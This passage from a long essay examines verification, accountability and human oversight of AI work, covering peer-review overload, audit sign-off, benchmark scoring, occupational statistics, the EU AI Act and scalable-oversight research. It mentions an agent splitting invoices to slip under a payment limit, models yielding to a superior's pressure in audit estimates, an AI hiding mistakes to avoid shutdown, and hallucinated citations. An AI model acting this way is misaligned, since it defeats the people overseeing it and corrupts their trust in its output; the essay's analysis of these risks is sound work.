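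The theory fits the way AI spread. Chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on early, and people can judge all of these in seconds. But the paper doesn't measure either cost, and part of its conclusion follows from its definitions. In the model, once someone turns a check into something measurable, such as an automated test, it counts as execution, not verification. A team that writes a good set of tests has lowered the cost of checking in the ordinary sense, but in the model that work has only changed category. The verification that remains is by definition the part machines can't do, and finding out how large it is and how quickly it shrinks would take measurements from outside the model.

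*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) also argues that expensive verification discourages firms from handing work to AI agents, but it predicts that the effect will weaken wherever checking is hard only because nobody has invested in the tools. This is probably true of much office work, since until recently there was little reason to build software that checks a consultant's slides.

The scarcest input may be specifying work rather than verifying it. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), people would still have to specify new kinds of work even if machines could check all of it perfectly, because nobody can learn what to ask for from a test for the right answer. On this account, the human effort in a large, original project keeps growing with the project's size, and automatic checking only slows that growth.

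Another dispute is over whether firms will check too little. In the economic model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), they don't always. If firms' use of AI creates no shared risk and the amount of AI they use stays fixed, they may buy more verification than is good for society. Yet in the same model, moving a little money from additional AI to verification makes society better off. The problem is then how firms divide their spending between the two, which a rule that only required more checking might not fix.

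### Checking under load

Researchers already submit more papers than journals can comfortably check. Achim (2026) reports in *The Verification Bottleneck* that submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. For much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by 4–6% a year.

Reviewers have not kept up, although one widely quoted statistic is weaker evidence of this than it seems. In data from a large submission system, researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the number accepted stayed about level or rose slightly. Most of that period also came before AI could write a passable paper.

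Achim turns the argument of Catalini and colleagues into a model of peer review. Editors can't see how good a paper is before review, but they can see how ambitious it is. Ambitious papers used to take a lot of work, which discouraged weaker researchers from attempting them. AI reduces that work, so ambition becomes a poorer guide to quality and reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers, which gives them less reason to volunteer. Past a certain point, making papers easier to produce stops adding to verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if editors use their reviewers as well as possible.

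Achim cites a study that gives some evidence for the first step. Among AI-assisted manuscripts, more sophisticated writing went with a lower chance of publication, the reverse of the pattern among human-written ones. The conclusion doesn't hold when editors can observe quality directly. In that case, the same progress in AI does no harm and may increase both reviewing and verified knowledge. Better checking technology and more informative screening before review also help.

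arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, responded to the load by rationing. From October 1, 2026, it allowed each submitter two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap and reported 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. That is also 70% above the monthly average for 2025, so most of the increase is very recent. Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. A cap treats a prolific researcher's third good paper like anyone else's third bad one, so it saves moderators' time without telling them anything about quality.

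OpenAI's October 6 mathematics release brought a similar load all at once: 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion," as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release*.

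OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is 0.4% of them, but it counts only problems found in the first day, so it isn't an error rate. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, which leaves about 400 without it. If a specialist took a week to read each of those, checking them all would take one person about eight years of work.

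Software companies create the same problem for themselves when they pay for AI tools before they pay for people to review the results. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) compares this to adding machines at the start of a factory line without adding inspectors at the end. Work is still delayed, but now at the review stage. The paper predicts that companies will automate the checking of low-risk changes and save their reviewers' attention for risky ones, rather than hire reviewers without limit.

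### How far machine checking goes

If AI can produce proofs faster than people can read them, machines could check the proofs instead. In mathematics, this largely works. A proof that Lean has accepted can't contain a sign error, and anyone who doubts the result can run the check again, with almost none of the work each new reader used to have to do. This relieves what Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as the "trust bottleneck", which is that no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on.

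Writing a proof in Lean used to be slow enough to cancel much of the benefit of having it checked automatically, but AI is making it faster. De Moura gives the example of the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon, who settled a problem with a $1,000 prize and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. The chatbot's mistakes don't matter because Lean rejects any proof that contains one.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the kernel guarantees the statement as written in Lean, but only a reader can tell whether it is the conjecture in the paper's title. If the Lean version accidentally includes a condition that no number can meet, the theorem is true but empty, and the computer still accepts it. Readers also have to check for gaps, since Lean lets authors mark a missing step with the word "sorry" and carry on, though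 a simple search finds these. Reading a page of definitions is far less work than reading a hundred pages of proof, so the bottleneck is much reduced but not removed.

A proof checker also can't tell whether a result is important or whether its authors gave proper credit. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking academic norms in earlier papers. The company replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Importance and proper credit affect whether a journal should publish the theorems, but not whether they are true.

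Automated checking is much less reliable for science in general than for mathematics. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) finds that current systems still miss many serious errors, and proposes recording what researchers notice in their ordinary reading so that others can build on it. Mathematics is unusual because authors can state exactly what would make their work correct. Most paid work has no such statement, or one that covers only part of the job, like the APEX-SWE tests that accepted invented users.

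Machine checking should spread to the parts of jobs that have an exact standard. Software can confirm that a tax return adds up and applies the right rates, which saves an accountant the time of checking by hand. But it can't confirm that the client mentioned the flat he rents out, unless the rent appears in a record it can read. An accountant who knows the client may think to ask about other income.

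## Judgment under accountability

When accountants finish auditing a company, they issue an audit opinion, a short statement on whether investors and lenders can rely on the company's accounts. Suppose a trainee or an AI system drafts the opinion and an auditor signs it unchanged. A benchmark that graded the file would give the draft and the signed version the same score. But once she has signed, a regulator can ask the auditor why she accepted the client's estimate of unpaid bills, and can fine her or take away her license if her answer is poor.

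*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Here the auditor is the actor and the regulator is the forum, though a court or professional body could also be one. The consequences need only be possible, so an auditor whom the regulator never punishes is still accountable. Publishing her working papers wouldn't be enough to make her accountable, because nobody in particular would have to examine them. A trainee who drafts the opinion is also accountable, but usually to the auditor rather than the regulator.

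Accountability differs from accuracy, because a draft is right or wrong before anyone signs it. It also differs from causal responsibility. If an assistant copies last year's figure into this year's accounts, the assistant caused the error, but the auditor has to explain how it got through. Legal liability, such as having to pay damages, is only one possible consequence of being accountable. A professional body can discipline an auditor nobody has sued, and an audit firm can settle a lawsuit without explaining anything.

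### What accountability does to judgment

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the psychological research, found that having to answer for a decision makes people decide more carefully only under certain conditions. People think hardest when they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify themselves, when they don't know what their audience believes, and when the audience cares about how they reached the decision, not just the result.

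An auditor who can't guess what the regulator thinks has to look for weak points in her own reasoning. If she knows her boss wants to keep the client happy, she can avoid that effort by adopting the boss's view. If she has already signed, she may look for reasons she was right. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Philip Tetlock called this last response "post-decisional bolstering" and said it makes people more extreme and more rigid.

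Even the favorable findings may not carry over to an audit firm. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) points out that participants in most of the experiments didn't know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they looked for ones they could defend to anybody. Real organizations write their procedures down, and auditing standards spell them out in detail. An auditor can then protect herself by following the checklist, even when it misses the problem.

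Judging people only by results has its own dangers. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady earnings growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services, at a cost to the company.

Studies outside the usual laboratory setting are also discouraging. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, making people accountable for either their reasoning or their results did not improve their moral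 judgments. Having to sign may therefore improve the auditor's judgment, have no effect on it or make it worse, depending on who will question her and when.

### An AI assistant under pressure

An AI assistant has no license or career to protect, but people can still pressure it. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine AI models estimate account balances for a senior associate on the audit of a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, $1.1 million less than the audit team expected. Management attributed the difference to two items of $550,000 each, but its documents supported only one, so the evidence supported setting aside $1.4 million. Someone then disputed the model's estimate without offering any new evidence.

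The models lowered their estimates in only 2 of 371 trials when the client's chief financial officer asked for a lower figure, which would have made profits look better. But two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, lowered theirs in 81 of 86 trials when the partner in charge of the audit asked. The six OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely lowered their estimates for anyone, but they raised them in 25% of trials when the partner asked for a higher figure, compared with 4% when a message only asked them to confirm or revise. The evidence hadn't changed, though a higher figure is the cautious choice in an audit.

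Wang also had the financial officer hint at a job for the associate. The models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the officer added a remark about moving offices. When a partner hinted at a promotion, the three GPT-6 models escalated in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. The accountants' code of ethics treats a client's job offer as a threat to independence, but largely lets accountants judge how to respond to a superior's hint.

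In older experiments, human auditors gave way to superiors and, up to a point, to clients. Most of the models resisted the client, but the comparison is indirect because the pressure on them was milder. It is also unclear why they resisted. They may have learned the profession's rules, or an AI may simply be hard to tempt with a job that would go to somebody else. Either way, they faced no personal sanction, so a threat of punishment isn't the only way to get that behavior.

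### What a benchmark takes away

Nobody signs a benchmark deliverable. In GDPval, for example, no one had to take responsibility for the grant-assessment tool. The model is also not called back to explain its choices, and when it makes an error, it loses a comparison or a point on a rubric.

Under the most common scoring rule, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) observes that guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

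A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses c points and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)c

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of nine points, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such a threshold in the instructions, and doing so in established benchmarks instead of only in special tests of hallucination.

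An auditor who can't get enough evidence can issue a disclaimer of opinion, a formal statement that she has not been able to form one. GDPval has no equivalent. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a longer prompt meant to bring out its best work. They told the model to mention any part of the task it couldn't solve, but still to hand in something as close to complete as possible. They also asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, which doesn't count toward the win rate. This approach is reasonable for testing what a model can produce, but it gives the model no credit for recognizing when it should stop.

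A finished AI draft may also make the person who has to sign it less willing to admit uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that this happened even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. An auditor who starts with a confident draft may therefore be less likely to issue a disclaimer of opinion than one who starts with the client's files.

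### Eighteen disasters in a thousand tasks

Averages also don't show how bad the worst failures are. A second group of experts rated a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's work. They rated about 29% as bad (unfit for use) or worse, including 3% as catastrophic, a category for failures such as recommending fraud, insulting a customer or suggesting something that would physically hurt someone. In another 23% of ratings, the second expert disagreed with the first and thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

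The table converts these shares into numbers per thousand tasks, using GPT-5's win rate of 39%. It counts the other 610 drafts as losses and assumes that the rated sample was typical of those losses.

| Second expert's rating | Share of losses | Per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 3% | 18 |
| Bad | 26% | 159 |
| Acceptable but subpar | 48% | 293 |
| Better than the professional's | 23% | 140 |

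The numbers would be lower if some of the 610 were ties, and higher if some winning drafts also contained dangerous mistakes, since the second group rated only losing drafts. There is also no human rate to compare them with, because the experts didn't rate the professionals' work for severity.

If each task takes about one working day, someone who handed in GPT-5's draft every day without reading it would submit about four catastrophic drafts in a year of 230 working days. A second model with the same 39% win rate and no catastrophic failures would tie with GPT-5 on the benchmark, but an auditor who has to answer for each opinion would much rather sign the second model's drafts.

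The ratings date from 2025 and cover only GPT-5. GPT-5.2 Pro later lost just 26% of its comparisons. If its losses were as severe as GPT-5's, about 75 drafts per thousand would be bad or worse, including about 8 catastrophic ones. But the severity may have differed, because a better model could avoid the crudest mistakes, or its remaining mistakes could be the subtle ones that do the most damage.

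### The person nearest the machine

Having a person sign off on AI work makes someone accountable, but it may be the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can be blamed for a system they have little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the human operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

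One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the news coverage focused on their errors and largely ignored the control room's design and the managers' decisions.

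An auditor with fifty AI-drafted opinions to sign by Friday could not check them properly, but each would carry her name. She couldn't count on much sympathy for relying on a machine. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people punished a decision-maker no less for following an AI's advice than for following a person's.

Courts now regularly see cases about lawyers' use of AI. In July 2026, Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* reported that a court had sanctioned a lawyer over invented citations, which the court suspected came from AI, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one attorney's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation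 Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who imposed sanctions that ended an attorney's case, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

Lawyers who file invented citations are mostly not in a moral crumple zone, because they had control over the error and could have looked up each citation in minutes. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case that comes closer, in which a judge found that three attorneys had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with authorities that AI had invented. One of them, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two and none on him. A forum that asks questions can consider how much control each person had, which makes a crumple zone less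 likely than when newspapers assign the blame.

The opposite problem is that nobody feels answerable. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that this can happen when a school leaves it unclear who checks an AI's suggestions, because a teacher can then say that "the model suggested it." It proposes making clear, before a decision, who has the authority to make it and who will review it. An audit firm could do the same, but it would also need to give its auditors enough time to read what they sign.

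### Can an AI be accountable?

Many people would say that only a human can sign the opinion, because accountability requires consequences that matter to whoever suffers them. An AI can answer the regulator's questions, but it has no savings, license or freedom to lose, so the regulator can't impose consequences that would matter to it.

Bovens's definition is less demanding. It doesn't require consequences to hurt, and it includes blocking a decision among them. A regulator could block a decision drafted by an AI. The definition also allows organizations to be actors, even though they have no feelings. An AI system can explain a decision and answer questions about it, so it could satisfy much of the definition.

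Punishing a company works because it affects people. When a regulator fines an audit firm, its partners lose income and have a reason to change how they work. A fine on an AI system affects nobody unless the money belongs to someone else. Accountability also requires that whoever made a decision be available to answer questions about it, which may come years after the audit. By then, the firm may have replaced the model. Its successor could read the records but would be explaining another system's decision.

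Today's AI systems are not accountable in the way an auditor is, but much of the reason is the institutions around them, and these can change. Three arrangements could partly substitute for a personal sanction.

A firm could insure the AI's audit opinions. Investors who relied on a wrong one would get compensation, perhaps sooner than by suing an auditor, and insurers would charge more for models with bad records. But insurance doesn't oblige anyone to explain the decision, and a firm with generous cover has less reason to check the AI's work. A human auditor also has insurance to cover damages, but she can still lose her license after a bad audit, so she has a reason to be careful.

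Making the developer liable would put the consequences on an organization that can change the model, and would reduce the mismatch between blame and control that Elish describes. The strongest objection is that the developer knows nothing about the client. It can explain how it tested the model, but not why the model accepted one customer's payment plan as evidence and rejected another's. The audit firm may also have supplied the wrong files or altered a model it had downloaded. Dividing the liability would be fairer, with the developer answering for general faults and the firm for how it used the model. Someone at the firm would still have to account for each audit opinion.

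Shutting the system down, like striking an auditor off the register, prevents further bad opinions, whether or not the AI cares about being shut down. But the threat of losing a license also makes auditors more careful, and the threat of shutdown could do this only if the AI took it into account. An AI that did so would have a reason to hide its mistakes. Defenders of shutdown can answer that deterrence is unnecessary because a developer can retrain a faulty model, whereas a regulator can't correct a careless auditor as directly. Even then, regulators would hesitate to withdraw a model over one bad opinion if thousands of firms used it, because of the disruption.

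Together, these arrangements can compensate victims and correct faults, but they don't provide a person who considered a particular client's accounts, decided the evidence was good enough, and can be called on to defend that decision.

### Abilities and positions

Part of what people want from an accountable auditor is ability, which researchers can measure in an AI. One example is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated AI makes many estimates with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) examines the related trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. Its experiments use short factual questions, which are much simpler than an auditor's judgment about how many customers won't pay. It also warns that methods that look for disagreement among a model's answers can miss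 systematic errors, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

Escalation can also be measured. Wang made referral to a senior colleague one of four possible responses and counted how often each model chose it. When the partner hinted at promotion, the models differed enough to matter to a firm choosing one. A good test would also have to count unnecessary referrals, since an assistant that escalates everything is no help.

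Giving reasons is harder to assess, because a fluent justification may have little to do with how the model reached its estimate. A tester can check whether the reasons cite the right documents, then remove one of those documents and see whether the estimate changes. Human auditors also invent reasons after the fact, so the test shouldn't require perfection from a model.

Holding a license, signing an opinion and having to appear before a regulator are social positions that depend, like the authority to govern, on what other people have agreed to, and no test of the AI can measure them. Two firms could get identical drafts from the same model, yet only one might have a partner who answers for the opinion. Good results on calibration and escalation would be a reason to consider letting AI systems sign audit opinions, but a legislature that allowed this would still have to decide whom investors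 could question if a company went bankrupt a month after a clean opinion.

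## Overseeing AI as a kind of work

AI oversight means watching what AI systems do, judging whether it is acceptable, and being able to correct or stop them. An auditor usually examines a company's accounts once a year, but someone has to monitor AI agents that pay the company's bills as they work, because the agents can repeat a mistake hundreds of times in a morning. More and more people do this kind of work for part of their week, but official statistics barely record it. Economic-value benchmarks take their occupations and tasks largely from those statistics, so they mostly leave it out too.

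### What overseers do

Suppose a wholesaler lets AI agents pay its suppliers. Oversight there would include at least eight activities.

| Activity | At the wholesaler | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | The finance manager lets agents pay up to $5,000, and only to bank accounts already on file | A written rule |
| Approving actions | A clerk decides whether a $12,000 payment may go out | A click |
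| Reviewing output | The clerk compares a sample of yesterday's payments with the invoices | Corrections, if any |
| Reading logs | An engineer notices that one agent has been splitting large invoices into payments under $5,000 | Often nothing |
| Testing before release | The engineer runs a new version on last year's invoices, with some fakes mixed in | A test report |
| Auditing developers | An outside auditor checks whether the model's developer tests it as thoroughly as it says | An audit report |
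| Handling incidents | After an agent pays a fraudster, staff call the bank and look for the cause | An incident report |
| Deciding to stop | The finance manager suspends all the agents, although suppliers will have to wait | Unpaid bills |

A benchmark could grade the test report or the audit report like any other file. The clerk's click to approve the payment would be harder to grade, because whether it was right depends on what she knew about the supplier.

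The clerk verifies a payment by comparing it with its invoice. The agent that splits invoices would pass every such check, because each payment goes to the right supplier and stays under the limit. Only someone who follows the agent over time will see the problem, which is in the pattern of payments. *Work Agents* separates responsibilities that end when the result is delivered from those that continue across later stages and events. Oversight is of the second kind, because it continues for as long as the agents are running.

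Oversight also differs from being accountable for what the agents do. The finance director may have to explain a fraud to the board without ever having opened a log, and the engineer who reads the logs every day may answer to nobody outside the team. Firms may have reason to combine the two, since people sometimes watch more carefully when they know they will have to explain the outcome. Oversight does require being able to suspend the agents, or to reach someone who can, so an engineer who can only read the logs is just an observer.

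### One worker, one occupation

US statistical agencies sort jobs using the Standard Occupational Classification, a list of 867 detailed occupations that O*NET uses as the basis for its own. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* explains that each worker gets a single code. A worker whose job combines two occupations gets the code for the one that requires more skill, or for the one that takes more time if the skill levels are about equal.

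An accountant who supervises AI agents for ten hours a week is still counted as an accountant. If ten million people spent that much time supervising AI, their oversight would add up to 2.5 million full-time jobs, but employment figures would show no new occupation.

Occupational statistics also capture only some of the work of supervising people. In professional fields, statisticians class supervisors with the workers they supervise because they consider the work similar. In service, sales, office and manual jobs, supervisors get their own category only if they spend at least 80% of their time supervising. These rules concern human subordinates, so a programmer who directs AI agents all day would presumably still be classed as a programmer.

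The classification also changes slowly. The current version dates from 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* schedules its replacement for 2028. The government then intends to consider revisions every ten years, so an occupation that misses the 2028 list may have to wait until 2038. The slow pace serves a purpose, because economists need stable categories to compare employment across decades. A new occupation must also be detectable in household or business surveys, which is hard when the people who do the work are spread across every industry under other titles.

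Oversight can eventually become an occupation. Financial examiners (who check that banks follow the rules), building inspectors and air traffic controllers all have their own occupational codes. They also do this work full-time, which few overseers of AI do yet.

### What O*NET contains

O*NET could record oversight sooner because it lists tasks as well as occupations, so adding one task under "accountants" would be enough. The latest release, from August 2026, has 18,838 established tasks in its *Task Statements* file. The *Emerging Tasks* file has another 338 new or revised tasks that are candidates for future surveys.

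The February 2026 version of O*NET's emerging list had no task that consists of supervising, reviewing or correcting an AI system. "AI" appeared only in a column that shows where each suggestion came from. The nearest task was for transportation managers, who "direct the use of drones and autonomous vehicles" for deliveries. Another task, for police supervisors, was reading subordinates' reports for mistakes, which is close to what many people now do with an agent's work.

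The database could still include such tasks in two ways. Some oversight may be covered by general statements among the established tasks, such as those about monitoring computer systems. A few oversight tasks may also have been added since February, since the August release updated the emerging tasks for 49 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

New tasks in O*NET normally start with workers, as Lewis, Gregory and Morris (2025) describe in *Adding Drone-Specific Tasks to the O*NET Database*. O*NET surveys people in an occupation and invites them to write in tasks that its list lacks. Once a year, analysts check these suggestions for ones that several people have made. They word a new statement and put it in the next survey of that occupation. The statement stays if at least 25% of respondents rate it relevant.

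Each step takes time, and the next survey can be years away. On O*NET OnLine, the task data for computer hardware engineers date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and some of the more detailed activity data date from 2014. Survey response rates have also fallen, and in its request for permission to continue the surveys, O*NET (2024) explained that it was contacting more businesses and experts to compensate. To speed up the analysts' part, the program now uses software for some of the reviewing, as Klein, Pontikes and colleagues (2025) describe in *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System*.

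The 25% rule also makes it harder to include work that is spread thinly across occupations. If one in five accountants supervised AI agents and only they rated the task relevant, the task would fall below the threshold for accountants. The same could happen in every other occupation, even if millions of people did the task overall.

The drone project shows that the process can be much quicker. Lewis and colleagues gave GPT-4 the existing task list for each of 923 occupations and asked what was missing. This produced 9,366 suggestions for less than $40. Analysts picked out the 103 that concerned drones, discarded or reworded many, and sent 62 to a panel of 12 drone experts. O*NET published 53 new tasks and two revised ones in May 2025. O*NET could do the same for AI oversight as soon as somebody chose the topic.

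The O*NET program's current plans for AI mostly leave out the work of overseeing it. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, recommend up to 16 indices of how far AI can perform or assist with the work in each occupation. These would cover oversight only if someone added oversight tasks to the task list. A revised set of questions about working conditions will include electronic performance monitoring, in which software usually monitors the worker.

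A task missing from O*NET is hard to include in GDPval, because contributors had to match each request to an O*NET task. A contributor who had spent the week correcting an AI agent's invoices could have submitted the invoices, but would have struggled to find an O*NET task that described correcting them.

### A cost with no product

Even a perfect list of tasks would not settle how to price them. Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler approves or rejects 1,000 large payments in 100 hours, at $30 an hour. She rejects one, which would have sent $400,000 to a fraudster. GDPval's method would price her work at $3,000, the same as if all 1,000 payments had been fine.

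The $400,000 isn't recorded anywhere, because the wholesaler still has it. If she had missed the fraud, the investigation and the lawyers' fees would have counted as economic activity. The wholesaler can also never be sure how much she saved, since a payment that looks fraudulent may be going to an honest supplier with a new bank account.

The company's books record her wages as a cost. If the company cut her job, profits would rise by $3,000 and measured productivity would improve, until a fraudulent payment went through. Insurance, maintenance and fire inspections have the same problem, and firms pay for them anyway, often because a law or an insurer requires it. Overseeing AI is unusual because the agents' output per hour is easy to measure and rising quickly, so each hour of human checking appears to hold up more output every year.

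### More to watch

In October 2026, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* reported figures from Anthropic's securities filing. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

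The 45-fold increase in code matters for oversight. If reading one engineer's daily output took a colleague 20 minutes in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same pace would take 15 hours. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be reading faster, skipping some of the code, or leaving part of the review to AI. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it is not a typical employer, and 45 times as much code does not mean 45 times as much useful software.

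Coding benchmarks largely miss this change. Hua and colleagues point out that SWE-bench excludes code review and deployment. A high score is evidence about the part of the job that engineers are handing over to AI.

Governments are adding to the demand. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements a voluntary accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors could be in place a month before the standards they would audit against are settled.

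### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and policing. The requirement would usually cover an agent that sorts job applications, but not one that pays invoices.

The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people with suitable training must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires an organization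 that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties are not in force yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that a July amendment postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

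Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more specific than most such laws, and the stop button and the power to overrule the system are both worth having. But it only requires that people be able to oversee a system. It sets no standard for how many errors they should catch, so a company could meet every requirement on paper while employing a reviewer who approves everything.

### How well people do it

Psychologists have doubted for decades that people can do this job well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considered the operators of automated systems such as chemical plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they think a machine will control it better than a person, then ask a person to check that it does. The operator has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest, but gets little practice because the machine handles the routine work. Bainbridge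 also cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it.

A study of colonoscopies in Poland suggests that skills can fade quickly. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations that doctors did without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomized, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall. But if the tool did weaken the doctors' ability to spot growths themselves, it also made them worse at noticing growths the tool misses.

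Other experiments test the reviewing itself. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately added errors to the suggestions for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group whose suggestions were all correct. Because the second group received correct suggestions rather than none, part of the gap may come from the help those suggestions gave. Still, all the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so the result is discouraging for laws that rely on awareness of automation bias.

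In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. With no AI, or with an AI that had no racial preferences, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, they chose that group's candidates in up to 90% of cases. The candidates were equally qualified, so each choice was defensible on its own, and the bias was visible only across many choices. The participants were not professional recruiters, who might have resisted more, but a recruiter who handles three vacancies a month would also have little chance of seeing the pattern.

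Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the functions these policies give them. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use and by shifting the blame for its mistakes to the people who were supposed to catch them. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that their plan for overseeing it works.

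People can oversee complicated systems well. Air traffic controllers do so every day with very few disasters, but they have long training, strict limits on their hours, and displays built for the purpose, while a clerk who approves an AI agent's payments between other jobs has none of these.

### How well AI does it

If people struggle to oversee AI, other AI systems can help them or replace them. Research on this is called scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In debate, one of the best-known procedures, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone can recognize it when the opposing system points it out.

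In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who could question an unreliable chatbot while working on difficult problems did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. Later experiments with simple methods have been less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* tested procedures in which people knew that the model was usually but not always right, and found that these procedures gave no overall advantage. In one of its studies, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

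The newer paper also suggests why the early successes may not last. Its researchers reanalyzed data from earlier work and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how much the gap in ability between overseer and overseen matters. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to catch or outargue the other, and expressed the models' general ability on an Elo scale. They then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

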